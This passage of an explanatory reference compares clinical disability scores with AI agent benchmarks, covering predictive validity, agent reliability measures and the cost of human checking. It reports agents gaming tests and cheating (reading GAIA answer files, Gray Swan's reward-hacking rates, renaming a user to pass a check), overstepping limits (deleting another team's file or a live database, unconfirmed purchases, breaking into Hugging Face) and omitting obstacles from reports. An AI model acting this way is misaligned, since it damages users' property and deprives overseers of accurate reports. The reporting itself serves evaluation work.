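| Software or a website that the agent uses | Check that the test still works, then rerun the items that use it |
| The grader | Score saved runs again with the new grader |
| The agent's duties or permissions | Add and run items for the new work |
| A serious mistake has occurred in use | Add the case to the battery and rerun that item in several variations |
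| Nothing, as far as the firm knows | Run a small sample every month, in case the supplier has changed something unannounced |

When a new model arrives, the firm should run both it and the old one, if the old one is still available, on the same tasks with the same settings and grader. If the old model's score has also dropped, the test or the software has probably changed. A quick check with 20 tasks per version can't replace this comparison, because at a success rate of about 80%, the two versions would have to differ by about 25 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. It can show that the new agent can no longer open the calendar, but staff should keep approving its payments until the full results are in.

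## Does the score predict what happens after discharge or deployment?

Patients who score higher on activities of daily living scales are more likely to go home from hospital and to manage there without paid help, but the scores lead to wrong predictions for many people. There is much less evidence for AI, because few researchers have checked whether benchmark scores predict how systems perform after deployment.

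Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts a later outcome that matters, such as needing a carer a year later. Construct validity is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A measure can have one without the other. Age, for example, helps predict who will need a carer, but it doesn't measure how well someone gets dressed. A score can also have very little measurement error and still lack both kinds of validity.

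### Katz's index against tests of ability

Katz's team reasoned that if their index reflected something biologically basic, it should predict patients' outcomes better than a purely physical or purely mental test. They tested this in their 1970 study of patients aged 50 or over who had gone home from a hospital for the chronically ill. They enrolled 300 patients from 1963 onwards and analysed 270, because they could not use the movement test to rank the other 30 with the rest.

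Two years later, the researchers graded how well patients walked and asked how often they had left the house in the previous two weeks. They also recorded how long each patient survived. The table shows how closely patients' ranking on each test matched their ranking on each outcome, where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one.

| Test at the start | Walking after two years | Getting out of the house after two years | Survival |
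|---|---|---|---|
| Katz index | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Movement and strength | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Raven reasoning test | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Orientation | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

The index and the movement test are practically tied on the first two outcomes, given that each figure has a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.16. The index's lead over the two mental tests is larger, but it could also be due to chance. Only the Raven test significantly predicted survival. Katz and colleagues wrote that their index had done "as well or better" than the other measures and felt that this strengthened their theory, but the figures show only that it did about as well.

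They describe the index as the only test that predicted both walking and getting out of the house at the 10% significance level, but their table shows that the movement and Raven tests also predicted both at the 5% level. The statement is true at the 1% level, so "10%" is probably a misprint.

The sample may have made the index look slightly less predictive than it is. It included only patients who had gone home, so it left out those who were too dependent to do so. A narrower range of scores usually weakens a correlation, and probably did so especially for the measure most closely tied to the decision about who could go home. The researchers also analyzed each test separately, so we can't tell from their results whether the index adds predictive information when a hospital already has the movement results.

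The index is better supported as a guide to how much help people will need. Among patients partly paralysed by a stroke, 79% of those graded D to G when they left a rehabilitation hospital had attendants from outside the family a year after the stroke, compared with 45% of those graded B or C. When patients were divided only by whether they could go to the toilet alone, the two groups later needed significantly different amounts of help. These figures leave out help from relatives.

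Other scales give similar results. *Katz Index of Independence in ADL. Reliability and Validity in Short-Term Care*, the Swedish study of 100 elderly hospital patients, found that most of the dependent patients were dead or in institutions a year later. Hopman-Rock and colleagues cite a strong correlation (0.88) between scores on the Canadian SMAF and the nursing time that people needed, but this concerns present needs, which are easier to estimate than next year's.

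### Who goes home?

Wylie checked the Barthel Index against the records of 1,223 stroke patients in Baltimore. Patients with higher admission scores were less likely to die. He analysed improvement by admission score only for white patients. Doctors judged that 36% of those admitted with 0 to 15 points had improved by discharge, compared with 77% of those admitted with 60 or more. Patients who scored at least 75 at discharge were more likely to go home.

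The doctors made their discharge decisions without using the scores, so the agreement between the two was not automatic. When a decision and a score disagreed, the most common reason was that the patient had declined mentally, which the index doesn't cover. But Wylie's patients were all in hospital, and Hopman-Rock and colleagues found too little research to rate the index's validity among older people living at home.

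Later work has mostly used the FIM. The review *Physical functioning factors predicting a return home after stroke rehabilitation* covers 45 studies and 204,787 patients, about 71% of whom went home. When three of the studies were pooled, each extra FIM point on admission multiplied the odds of going home by 1.34. Ten points would then multiply the odds by almost 19, which is hard to believe. Without one outlying study, the figure drops to 1.04, and ten points multiply the odds by about 1.5. Five studies that adjusted for at least one other factor, such as age or family support, also gave 1.04.

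The review lists cut-offs of 40, 47, 60 and 71 for the total FIM score on admission, from studies in which patients above the cut-off were more likely to go home. A patient who scores 55 is above two of these cut-offs and below the other two. Even at discharge, the scores of patients who go home and those who don't overlap widely. In *Potential factors, including activities of daily living, influencing home discharge*, a study of 89 patients with one type of brain haemorrhage, FIM scores ranged from 45 to 126 among those who went home and from 18 to 105 among the rest.

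The most accurate cut-offs come from a Swiss study. In *Can I Discharge My Stroke Patient Home After Inpatient Neurorehabilitation?*, Ottiger, Lehnick and colleagues (2020) looked for the score that best separated patients who went home from those who went to a nursing home. They used LIMOS, a scale of 45 items, each scored from 1 to 5 by how much help the patient needs, so totals run from 45 to 225. For people who had lived alone, the best cut-off was 158. Of the 94 who went home, 88 scored above it (a sensitivity of 93.6%), and of the 43 who went to a nursing home, 41 did not (a specificity of about 95%). The cut-off did nearly as well or better in a second sample, but only 27 people there had lived alone.

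These results probably overstate how well the LIMOS score predicts where patients go after discharge, because the score influenced that decision. Before each discharge, staff met the patient and relatives to choose a destination, and they used the score as a basis for the discussion. Wylie's study avoided this problem. Ottiger and colleagues also did not know how long patients managed to stay at home, which matters more to a family than where the patient first went.

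Studies that follow patients for longer find weaker links. *Predicting follow-up living setting in patients with stroke* used eight variables, including FIM score, age and marital status, to predict whether people would be living at home three to six months later. It was right for 85.1% of them, but in Ottiger's first sample, predicting "home" for everyone would have been right 84% of the time. The area under the curve is a more useful figure. It was 0.85, which means that if you picked one patient living at home and one living elsewhere, the model would give the first a better chance of being at home about 85% of the time.

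Another American study, *Measure of functional independence dominates discharge outcome* (2015), found that the FIM's motor score and age on admission were the main predictors of outcome at discharge, but a model that combined them with walking distance accounted for only about 11% of the variation. Mayo Clinic's *Predicting functional independence and living setting three months after discharge* found that the best predictors were the FIM score at discharge and where the patient went, but both were only modest predictors. It suggests that education, income and brain scans might improve the forecasts.

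### The same score in different homes

Mahoney and Barthel warned in 1965 that a patient who scores the full 100 points may still be unable to live alone, because he might not be able to cook or keep house. Whether someone can go home also depends on what living there requires and who else is there.

In Ottiger's study, having help at home mattered a great deal. Patients who had lived alone left hospital with a median score of 181, almost the same as the 179 of those who had lived with family, but 31% of them went to a nursing home, compared with 11% of those with family. The cut-off that best predicted whether a patient would go home was 158 for people who had lived alone and 130 for those who had lived with family. A patient who scored 140 would therefore probably go home if he had lived with family and to a nursing home if he had lived alone.

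Of the 69 patients who had relatives at home and scored at or below the cutoff of 130, 30 still went home. Ottiger and colleagues did not record how willing or able the relatives were to help. They suggest that some families arrange to care for even a severely disabled person, while an already frail spouse may be unable to.

Where the patient lives matters as well. *Functional Predictors for Home Discharge after Hip Fracture* (Suzuki, Maeda and colleagues, 2020) studied 437 patients in Kure, a Japanese city of steep hillsides and islands. Some lived where going out meant walking at least 200 metres on slopes or steps. Their cut-off for going home was 65 out of 91 points on the FIM motor items, compared with 69 for people on flat ground, although one would expect the hillside patients to need a higher score. The difference may be due to chance, because only 45 hillside patients did not go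 home.

Two further measures, a six-minute walking test and a dementia scale, helped to predict where patients went after discharge, but only among those from the hillside. The best cutoffs were 150 metres on the walking test and 18 points on the dementia scale. Walking and stairs are only two of the 13 items in the FIM's motor score, and a patient can make up for low marks on them with high marks for eating and dressing.

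### Do benchmark scores predict results at work?

Very few studies relate an AI system's benchmark score to what happened after people started using it. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) concludes that researchers rarely validate benchmarks against deployment outcomes. One of the closest things to such a check is METR's finding that maintainers would reject about half of the code that passes automated tests, but nobody studied how the code performed in use.

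*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* examines 28 documented deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering, and finds that systems with strong benchmark results were often not reliably useful. The cases are good evidence that a high score doesn't guarantee usefulness, but they can't show how well scores predict it. That would also require following systems with low scores and counting successful deployments that attracted no attention.

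Researchers have more often examined whether benchmarks are well made than whether scores predict what happens after deployment. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence for construct validity, and some of that evidence was an argument, such as the claim that the tasks came from real coding work. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2% of the papers compared their results with a more realistic setting. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

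One of their examples shows how a benchmark can measure the wrong thing. The AIME, a mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. A model that does well on them may still do poorly when the numbers are larger. An invoice test with round totals would have the same fault.

When two experts read the same paper for the review, their agreement was only moderate, with an average kappa of 0.52. Bean and colleagues left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and their search ended with 2024. The percentages are therefore approximate, and newer agent benchmarks may be better or worse.

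*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares 56 benchmarks with each other using two standard ideas from psychology. Scores on tests of the same ability should correlate (convergent validity), and scores on tests of different abilities should not correlate too closely (discriminant validity). This comparison can reveal that a "reasoning" benchmark mostly measures something else, but it can't replace tracking how systems perform after deployment. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that, for benchmarks of economically useful work, tests of the benchmarks' structure and tests of their predictions led to different conclusions.

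*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) comes closer to a predictive test. It examines whether scores on common-sense benchmarks predict how models do on tasks that depend on common sense in context. It also examines incremental validity, which is whether a benchmark adds anything to a general measure of capability. Katz's study needed this second check too. However, the paper's outcomes are still results on other tasks, not customer complaints or hours of repair work.

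Human preferences are another substitute for outcomes. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) shows that models with higher scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, do not always rank higher on LMArena, where people choose between models' answers. But people may prefer a pleasant answer to a correct one, so a mismatch between the two rankings doesn't show which one would be more useful to a firm.

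The lack of follow-up matters because ordinary benchmark statistics don't show how a system will perform after deployment. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) explains that a score is usually used to infer results on unseen cases drawn at random, and that even this narrower inference needs supporting assumptions. The invoices a firm receives after deployment are not a random draw from a test set.

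### A study of the office battery

A study could test whether the office battery predicts what happens after deployment by scoring agents before release and then tracking how they perform. The design below is an example made for this reference.

Suppose 50 firms are about to start using office agents. Before each agent starts, researchers test it on the nine-item battery, configured as the firm will use it. They also record the model's score on a general benchmark and ask the manager to guess how often the agent will fail. Nobody at the firm sees the battery score, because a manager who knew an agent had scored low would watch it more closely, and the study would then be circular in the same way as Ottiger's.

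For six months the researchers count corrections by staff, complaints from customers or colleagues, and incidents that cost money or exposed private data, all per thousand tasks. Careful staff make more corrections, so an agent in a careful firm looks worse, and customers complain only about what they notice. The researchers therefore also have the same outside reviewers check a random sample of finished tasks from every firm.

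Serious incidents will probably be too rare to analyse. If one task in 10,000 goes badly wrong and each of the 50 firms gives its agent 6,000 tasks, there will be about 30 incidents in the study, fewer than one per firm. Corrections are much more common. Researchers need about 47 independent deployments to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.4 between battery scores and correction rates. If the 50 firms use only four different models, their deployments won't be fully independent, so the study will provide less information than 50 independent deployments would.

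Firms may also refuse to use agents that seem weak in early trials. The study would then contain mostly good agents, and the battery would seem to predict less than it does, as may have happened to Katz's index. The researchers could let the weak agents work alongside a clerk and have reviewers grade their output, which nobody would send out. If a supplier replaces a model during follow-up, the researchers should end that follow-up and score the new version separately.

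The study would mainly compare the battery, the general benchmark and the manager's guess. Researchers could set a cut-off using half of the firms and test it on the other half. Katz's result is a reason not to assume that the battery will predict best. If it only matches the benchmark, firms could forecast the total number of corrections with whichever test costs less. The battery might still help firms decide which jobs to give back to a person, but the study would have to check its item-by-item predictions separately.

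### When is checking worth the cost?

The best cut-off also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Youden's method, one of those Ottiger and colleagues used, picks the score with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. This gives both rates equal weight, even though sending home a patient who can't cope may do more harm than keeping one in care who could have managed. *Utility of Functional Status for Classifying Community Versus Institutional Discharges* (2010) called for research on whether the consequences of such errors justify moving the FIM's cut-off.

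With an office agent, the manager can put rough prices on the errors. Checking every task pays when

cost of a check < failure rate × share of failures caught × loss per failure.

Suppose the agent gets 2% of its tasks wrong, a clerk catches 80% of the mistakes, and each uncaught mistake costs $200. A check is then worth up to 0.02 × 0.8 × $200, or $3.20 a task. If the agent gets only 0.5% wrong, a check is worth no more than $0.80. A clerk who earns $45 an hour and spends two minutes on each check costs $1.50 a task, so checking saves money at the 2% error rate but not at 0.5%.

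| Failure rate | Share caught | Loss per failure | Most a check is worth | Average cost per task, unchecked | Average cost per task, with a $1.50 check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | $200 | $3.20 | $4.00 | $2.30 |
| 0.5% | 80% | $200 | $0.80 | $1.00 | $1.70 |
| 0.5% | 80% | $2,000 | $8.00 | $10.00 | $3.50 |
| 2% | 13.6% | $200 | $0.54 | $4.00 | $4.96 |

The last row uses the catch rate from Anthropic's experiment, in which 13.6% of testers refused a planted dangerous command. Invoice clerks may well do better. If they don't, the checks cost more than they save, and the firm should improve them or replace them with automatic ones before it adds more reviewers.

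The formula leaves out the clerk's time spent correcting mistakes. If each correction takes $20 of that time, a check on the first agent is worth $2.88 instead of $3.20. The formula also leaves out the delay from checking and the times when clerks change something that was right. Averages are a poor guide when a single mistake could ruin the firm.

The manager also has to estimate the failure rate. With a $1.50 check and a $200 loss, checking costs more than it saves when the failure rate is below about 0.94%. By the rule of three, she should keep checking every task until the agent has done about 320 varied tasks without a mistake, which lowers the upper limit on its failure rate to about 0.94%. After that, she could have a clerk check one task in twenty, which costs under eight cents per task on average and would help her notice if the agent got worse.

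Suppose the failure rate estimated from the battery is 0.5%, so the manager stops the checks, but the true rate in the firm's own work is 2%. Each task now costs $4.00 on average instead of $2.30. At 1,000 tasks a month, relying on the wrong forecast costs the firm $1,700 monthly.

The second and third rows of the table describe the same agent with the same failure rate. It is ready to work unchecked where a mistake costs $200 but not where one costs $2,000. Readiness therefore depends on the system, the task and the supervision together, much as a LIMOS score of 140 may be enough for a man with a wife at home but not for one who lives alone. The system includes its settings, because the prompts, scaffolds and computing power behind benchmark scores often differ from those in products, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out.

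A manager's approval should name the agent version, the tasks it may do, and the supervision each task requires. For example, she might approve this version of the agent, with its current scaffold, to reschedule internal meetings without review and to enter supplier invoices if a clerk reviews each one the same day. If the clerk leaves and nobody takes over, the agent is no longer ready to enter invoices, even though its software and score haven't changed. Similarly, the man with 140 points is no longer ready to live at home if his wife falls ill and nobody else can help him.

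## How do AI agents do on routine work?

By the summer of 2026, the best agents completed about 90% or more of the tasks on several tests of routine work, including retail customer service and errands on websites. These tests show less about whether an agent will succeed every time, and hardly anything about how much help it needs.

### Measuring reliability apart from success

In the most detailed study of how dependably agents work, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, reading files or several steps of reasoning. In the airline part of τ-bench, an agent changes bookings and issues refunds for a simulated customer. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

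The researchers ran every task five times. They also reworded instructions, simulated technical faults and changed data formats, such as writing "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00". After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They used the results to calculate twelve measures, grouped into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

An agent is consistent if it gets the same result each time it does the same task. If it succeeds in a share *p* of its runs, its outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². Five successes out of five give a score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because the result never changes. The other consistency measures cover whether the agent takes the same kinds of action each time, whether it takes them in the same order, and how much its costs vary. An auditor may care about the order, but a firm that wants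 a meeting moved probably doesn't mind whether the agent books the room before or after it changes the calendar. Rabanser and colleagues accept that some users will leave out the measure of order.

Robustness is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 68% when the instructions are reworded scores 0.85.

Predictability depends on the agent's confidence ratings. An agent is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, for example if it is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is the chance that it reports more confidence in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The overall predictability score reflects both. It is 1 minus the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result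 (1 for success, 0 for failure).

To assess safety, the researchers have a language model check the record of each run for broken rules, which they weight by severity. A broken rule counts even if no harm follows. For example, an airline agent might change a booking without checking the caller's identity. If the caller is the passenger, τ-bench would pass the run because the database ends up correct, even though skipping the check could let an impostor change a booking on another call.

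Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public page with the team's results, includes these three agents:

| | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent | Most reliable agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% | 74.6% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
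| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Discrimination alone | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Safety (not in the overall score) | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

### Has reliability lagged behind accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. causaLens' *What makes AI Agents Reliable?* quotes figures for GAIA from an earlier version of the study, in which accuracy rose by about 0.21 a year and reliability by 0.03. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, added to the study since then, were more accurate on GAIA than their predecessors but no more reliable.

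The sevenfold difference in the yearly figures greatly exaggerates how far reliability lags behind accuracy, because reliability scores have less room to rise. The least accurate agent in the table already has a reliability score of 0.69, partly because an agent that fails consistently earns a high consistency score. Between that agent and the most accurate one, the failure rate falls by about three-quarters, while the gap between the reliability score and a perfect 1 falls by about half.

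Most of that improvement is in predictability, which is 0.38 higher for the most accurate agent, while consistency and robustness are each 0.05 higher. But predictability rises with accuracy even if the agent gets no better at predicting its own mistakes. An agent that reports 90% confidence in everything scores 0.35 if it succeeds at 20% of tasks and 0.83 if it succeeds at 80%. The overall score therefore depends on accuracy more than the researchers intended, and the small difference in consistency is better evidence for their conclusion.

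The discrimination scores matter most for planning supervision, because they indicate whether a clerk could save time by checking only the tasks in which the agent reports low confidence. With the most accurate agent, this would work little better than picking tasks at random. The most reliable agent on Princeton's tracker did better, with a discrimination score of 0.75, so its ratings could help a clerk decide which tasks to check first. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines CORE-Bench, a benchmark on which most agents now do so well that accuracy hardly separates them. It reports that no agent's confidence appeared to distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones better than random guessing.

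Nearly all the agents coped well with technical faults, but the fault test was mild. Faults affected 20% of the agent's tool calls. According to the published pseudocode, the test software then retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third, so only about 2% of calls ended in an error the agent had to handle. Rewording requests with typos, abbreviations and casual phrasing, as found in real emails, reduced success more than the faults did. The most sensitive agent lost about a quarter of its successes.

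### Doubts about the reliability scores

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede in *New Paper* that people may not mind unpredictable failures once they are rare enough. They think high-stakes work without supervision would require accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach that. Much office work requires less. In the earlier invoice example, checking every task cost more than it saved once accuracy passed about 99.1%.

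The scores have also changed because of mistakes in the test. The original formula gave an outcome consistency of zero to any task with mixed results, so an agent that succeeded on a task four times out of five scored the same as one that succeeded three times. Outcome consistency ranged from 30% to 75% in the earlier version and now ranges from 55% to 87%, though the set of models has changed too.

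The team also found that agents could cheat on GAIA. The correct answers were in a file that the agent could open, and some agents went to websites that host copies of the benchmark. Other faults made the agents look worse than they were. For instance, agents failed every task with an Excel file because a piece of software was missing. The team fixed these problems before publishing the final results.

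A reviewer on PREreview, a site for open reviews of research papers, recommended the study but objected to giving every part of the score equal weight. A bank would care far more about broken rules than about varying costs. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a 2026 proposal, avoids this problem by keeping the measures separate and setting a minimum for each before testing starts. This suits a firm better than an average because steady costs can't make up for wrong payments.

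The reviewer also questioned the use of two general-purpose benchmarks, of agents' own confidence ratings, and of a language model as the judge of harm. The objection to the benchmarks is strong, because twenty-six airline tasks and a set of research questions are a narrow basis for a claim about agents in general, and the researchers tried only one scaffold on each. Their defence of the confidence ratings is more convincing, because most customers of the leading AI companies can only measure an agent's confidence by asking it. The judge was GPT-4o, which is older than most of the agents it assessed. Small differences in the safety scores can't be treated as meaningful until people have checked a sample of its verdicts.

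Rabanser and colleagues argue that their measures could have given early warning of real failures. In one, a Replit coding agent deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. In another, OpenAI's Operator bought something without the user's confirmation. Their claim is plausible, but they matched the measures to the failures afterwards and did not test those two systems to see whether their scores would have been unusual.

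The newest models on the tracker date from April and May 2026, so the results may not hold for models released since. One small programming test suggests that some newer agents are fairly consistent. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 on 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a popular framework for building websites. The agent succeeded in 58 of 63 runs and solved 20 of the 21 tasks at least once.

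If each task had three runs, the agent passed 18 or 19 of the 21 tasks every time, or 86% to 90%. The task it never passed accounts for three of the five failed runs, and the other two failures came from one or two others. If each run had independently had a 92% chance of success, the agent would have passed only about 78% of tasks all three times. The agent's manager could therefore expect most failures to come from a few tasks that she can identify, though 21 tasks are too few to be sure.

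### Customer service, websites and desktop software

Agents have improved greatly at retail customer service. In the original τ-bench study of June 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of runs on the retail tasks. By August 20, 2026, the top score was 91.9%, from Claude Opus 4.6, according to AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail*, a page that collects published results.

A shop that wants the agent to work alone also needs to know its pass^8, the share of tasks it completes on all eight attempts. Rankings often leave this out. An agent with an average success rate of 91.9% could have a pass^8 anywhere from 51% to 92%.

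Rankings can also include invalid results. One scaffold on Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard contained examples from the test, so the team removed that scaffold's results. Princeton has since stopped adding new models to the leaderboard to focus on reliability.

Success in customer service is also weak evidence of safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined 20 models' retail scores on τ²-bench, a later version of the test. The scores correlated at 0.60 with general capability. After controlling for capability, the paper found no link between the retail scores and results on a separate test of how models respond to harmful requests, though with so few models it could have missed one.

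Scores on web tasks vary much more. Steel.dev's July 2026 rankings list top scores of 97.0% on Online-Mind2Web, a test of everyday tasks on real websites, and 92.4% on GAIA. When researchers introduced GAIA in 2023, GPT-4 with plug-ins scored about 15% and people about 92%. Some of the GAIA gain may not reflect better ability if other testers' agents also found the answers online.

On the same site, the best scores were 51.9% on HealthAdminBench, which covers administrative work in healthcare, and 33.3% on ClawBench, another browser test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 set the ClawBench record, so newer models might do better. Claude Mythos 5, a more recent and stronger model, set the HealthAdminBench record. A clinic that chose an agent for its 97% on general web tasks could find that it does much worse on insurance forms.

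OSWorld tests whether agents can use a whole computer. Its 369 tasks involve ordinary programs such as spreadsheets, email and browsers, and a script then checks the resulting files and settings. In the first results, from April 2024, the best agent completed about 12% of the tasks, compared with about 72% for people. By early 2026, the best agents roughly matched the human figure on a corrected version of the test. The script checks only the final state. An agent that fills in the right cell but overwrites a colleague's notes elsewhere could still pass if the script doesn't check those notes.

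The best agents usually succeed at retail customer service and simple web tasks. At a 97% success rate, a firm with 200 such tasks a week would still have about six failures, which somebody has to find.

### From single tasks to whole jobs

An office agent also has to find information in several places and ask colleagues for what is missing. In December 2024, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University released TheAgentCompany, which simulates a small software firm with shared files, a project tracker and a chat system for messaging simulated colleagues. Its 175 tasks include programming, personnel and finance work. An agent that doesn't finish a task gets partial credit for the checkpoints it passes.

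In the first results, the best agent completed 24% of the tasks. Agents did better at programming than at administrative and financial work, although most people would find the office tasks easier. One agent could not find the colleague it needed on the chat system, so it gave another user that colleague's name. Today's agents are much stronger, so the 24% figure does not show what a current model can do. The renamed user is still a useful example for test designers, because the agent would have passed a check that required only a message to someone with the right name.

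Partial credit in TheAgentCompany measures only how far the agent got before it stopped. Unlike a FIM level, it doesn't show how much help the agent would need to finish the job, because nobody steps in to finish it. An agent with half the credit might leave a clerk two minutes of work or a whole morning's.

GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025, grades finished professional work, such as reports, spreadsheets and presentations. Experts from the relevant occupation compare the AI's version with a professional's, without knowing which is which. In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in about 48% of comparisons. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 had reached about 71%. The model gets complete instructions at the start and produces one result, so the test doesn't show whether it would notice that a crucial figure was missing or ask a sensible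 question.

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, appeared a month after GDPval. It uses 240 real freelance projects in fields such as animation, architecture and game design. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the work as at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. This doesn't contradict the 48% on GDPval, because the two tests cover different jobs and set different standards. An agent that fails to design a building may also still be able to enter an invoice. A test of routine office work would need much smaller and more common tasks than either of these tests has.

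Companies have newer tests of professional work, but the comparisons they publish often help little with staffing. In November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost. That comparison can help a buyer choose between the two models, but it doesn't show how many of the finished documents a manager could send out without correcting them.

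People who tried the new models early were less impressed. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, describes complaints about unproductive loops, confusing answers and tasks that the models ended too soon. OpenAI believes some reviewers missed last-minute improvements. The complaints are anecdotes, and nobody has counted how often these problems occur. Still, ending a task too soon is a fault that a manager would want a routine test to catch.

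### Cheating and leaving things out

An agent can finish a task in a way its user would never have accepted. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety, measures how often this happens in its reward hacking test and published the results in December 2026. Gray Swan counts a run as cheating if the agent tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

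Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and averages each model's cheating rate over 25 scenarios. The rates for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash below come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a news report on the test.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
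| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The rates vary so widely that a buyer should check a model's conduct as well as its success rate. Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so knowing the developer is not enough to judge a model's conduct. The rates probably don't show how often an agent would cheat in an ordinary office, because Gray Swan wrote the scenarios to test whether agents cheat, and many office tasks offer no tempting shortcut.

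The average also doesn't show whether a model cheats every time in one scenario or occasionally in all of them, since either could produce a rate of 4%.

OpenAI's own tests show that a new model can behave better in one respect and worse in another. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it described a test based on the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test measures whether a model stays within its limits when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without safeguards, overstepped its limits in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

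The GPT-6.2 models came out two months later. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, they took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

The office battery's item on reporting failed steps is meant to detect such omissions. OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce them. A firm that uses the same model in other software won't necessarily have those instructions.

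Reports from users show that such problems also occur outside tests, but not how often. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 incidents described in public posts. Nobody has verified the incidents. An AI classifier labelled 43% as overeagerness and 17% as destructive actions, with some in both groups. It rated about 79% as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe. The posts come largely from places where programmers write, and people rarely post about an agent that did what they asked.

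METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is much shorter and stricter. It lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions, and 25 of them involved both overstepping its task and some form of deception. Neither collection counts the tasks that went well, so a firm cannot calculate a failure rate from them, but both are good sources of cases to add to a battery.

### What the tests record

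The table compares these tests with the FIM. "Unsafe success" means the test can detect when an agent completed a task but broke a rule or did damage along the way.

| Test | Repeated runs | Level of help | Unsafe success | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIM, for comparison | Lowest level in the assessment period | Seven levels | Partly, since a patient who runs some risk loses a point | Hospital ward |
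| Rabanser and colleagues | Five runs, scored for consistency | No | Yes, through broken rules | Simulated airline and web research |
| τ-bench | Yes, scored with pass^k | No | Only if it changes the final database | Simulated shop and airline |
| OSWorld | No consistency score | No | Only if the script checks for it | Real programs on a test computer |
| TheAgentCompany | No consistency score | No, although the agent can ask simulated colleagues | Only if a checkpoint covers it | Simulated company |
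| GDPval | No consistency score | No | Only if it shows in the finished work | Real kinds of work, outside the workplace |
| Remote Labor Index | No consistency score | No | Only if it shows in the finished work | Past freelance projects, without the client |
| Gray Swan | Five repeats, averaged | No | Yes | Test environments |

The biggest gap is in the column on help, since none of the AI tests in the table grades how much a person had to do or counts the minutes it took. Somerstep and colleagues' autonomy scale does grade help, but only from a simulated user. Ordinary success rates can even discourage necessary questions. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an agent that asks more questions looks less successful and less efficient, whether or not it needed the answers.

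The tests also don't follow one agent through the usual conditions of office work. In an office, an agent works for months with the same staff, the same untidy supplier list and the same unwritten rules, and its mistakes may surface long after the task. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests as software and data change, but their own results come from fixed benchmarks.

No test in the table combines the measures for a single task either. Suppose an agent moves a meeting correctly on four days out of five, needs a reminder about the room on two of them, and once reads a colleague's private calendar to find a free hour. τ-bench's method would record the four successes, Gray Swan's might detect the agent reading the private calendar, and no test in the table would count the reminders.

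## What happens when the score is rewarded or the test is recognised?

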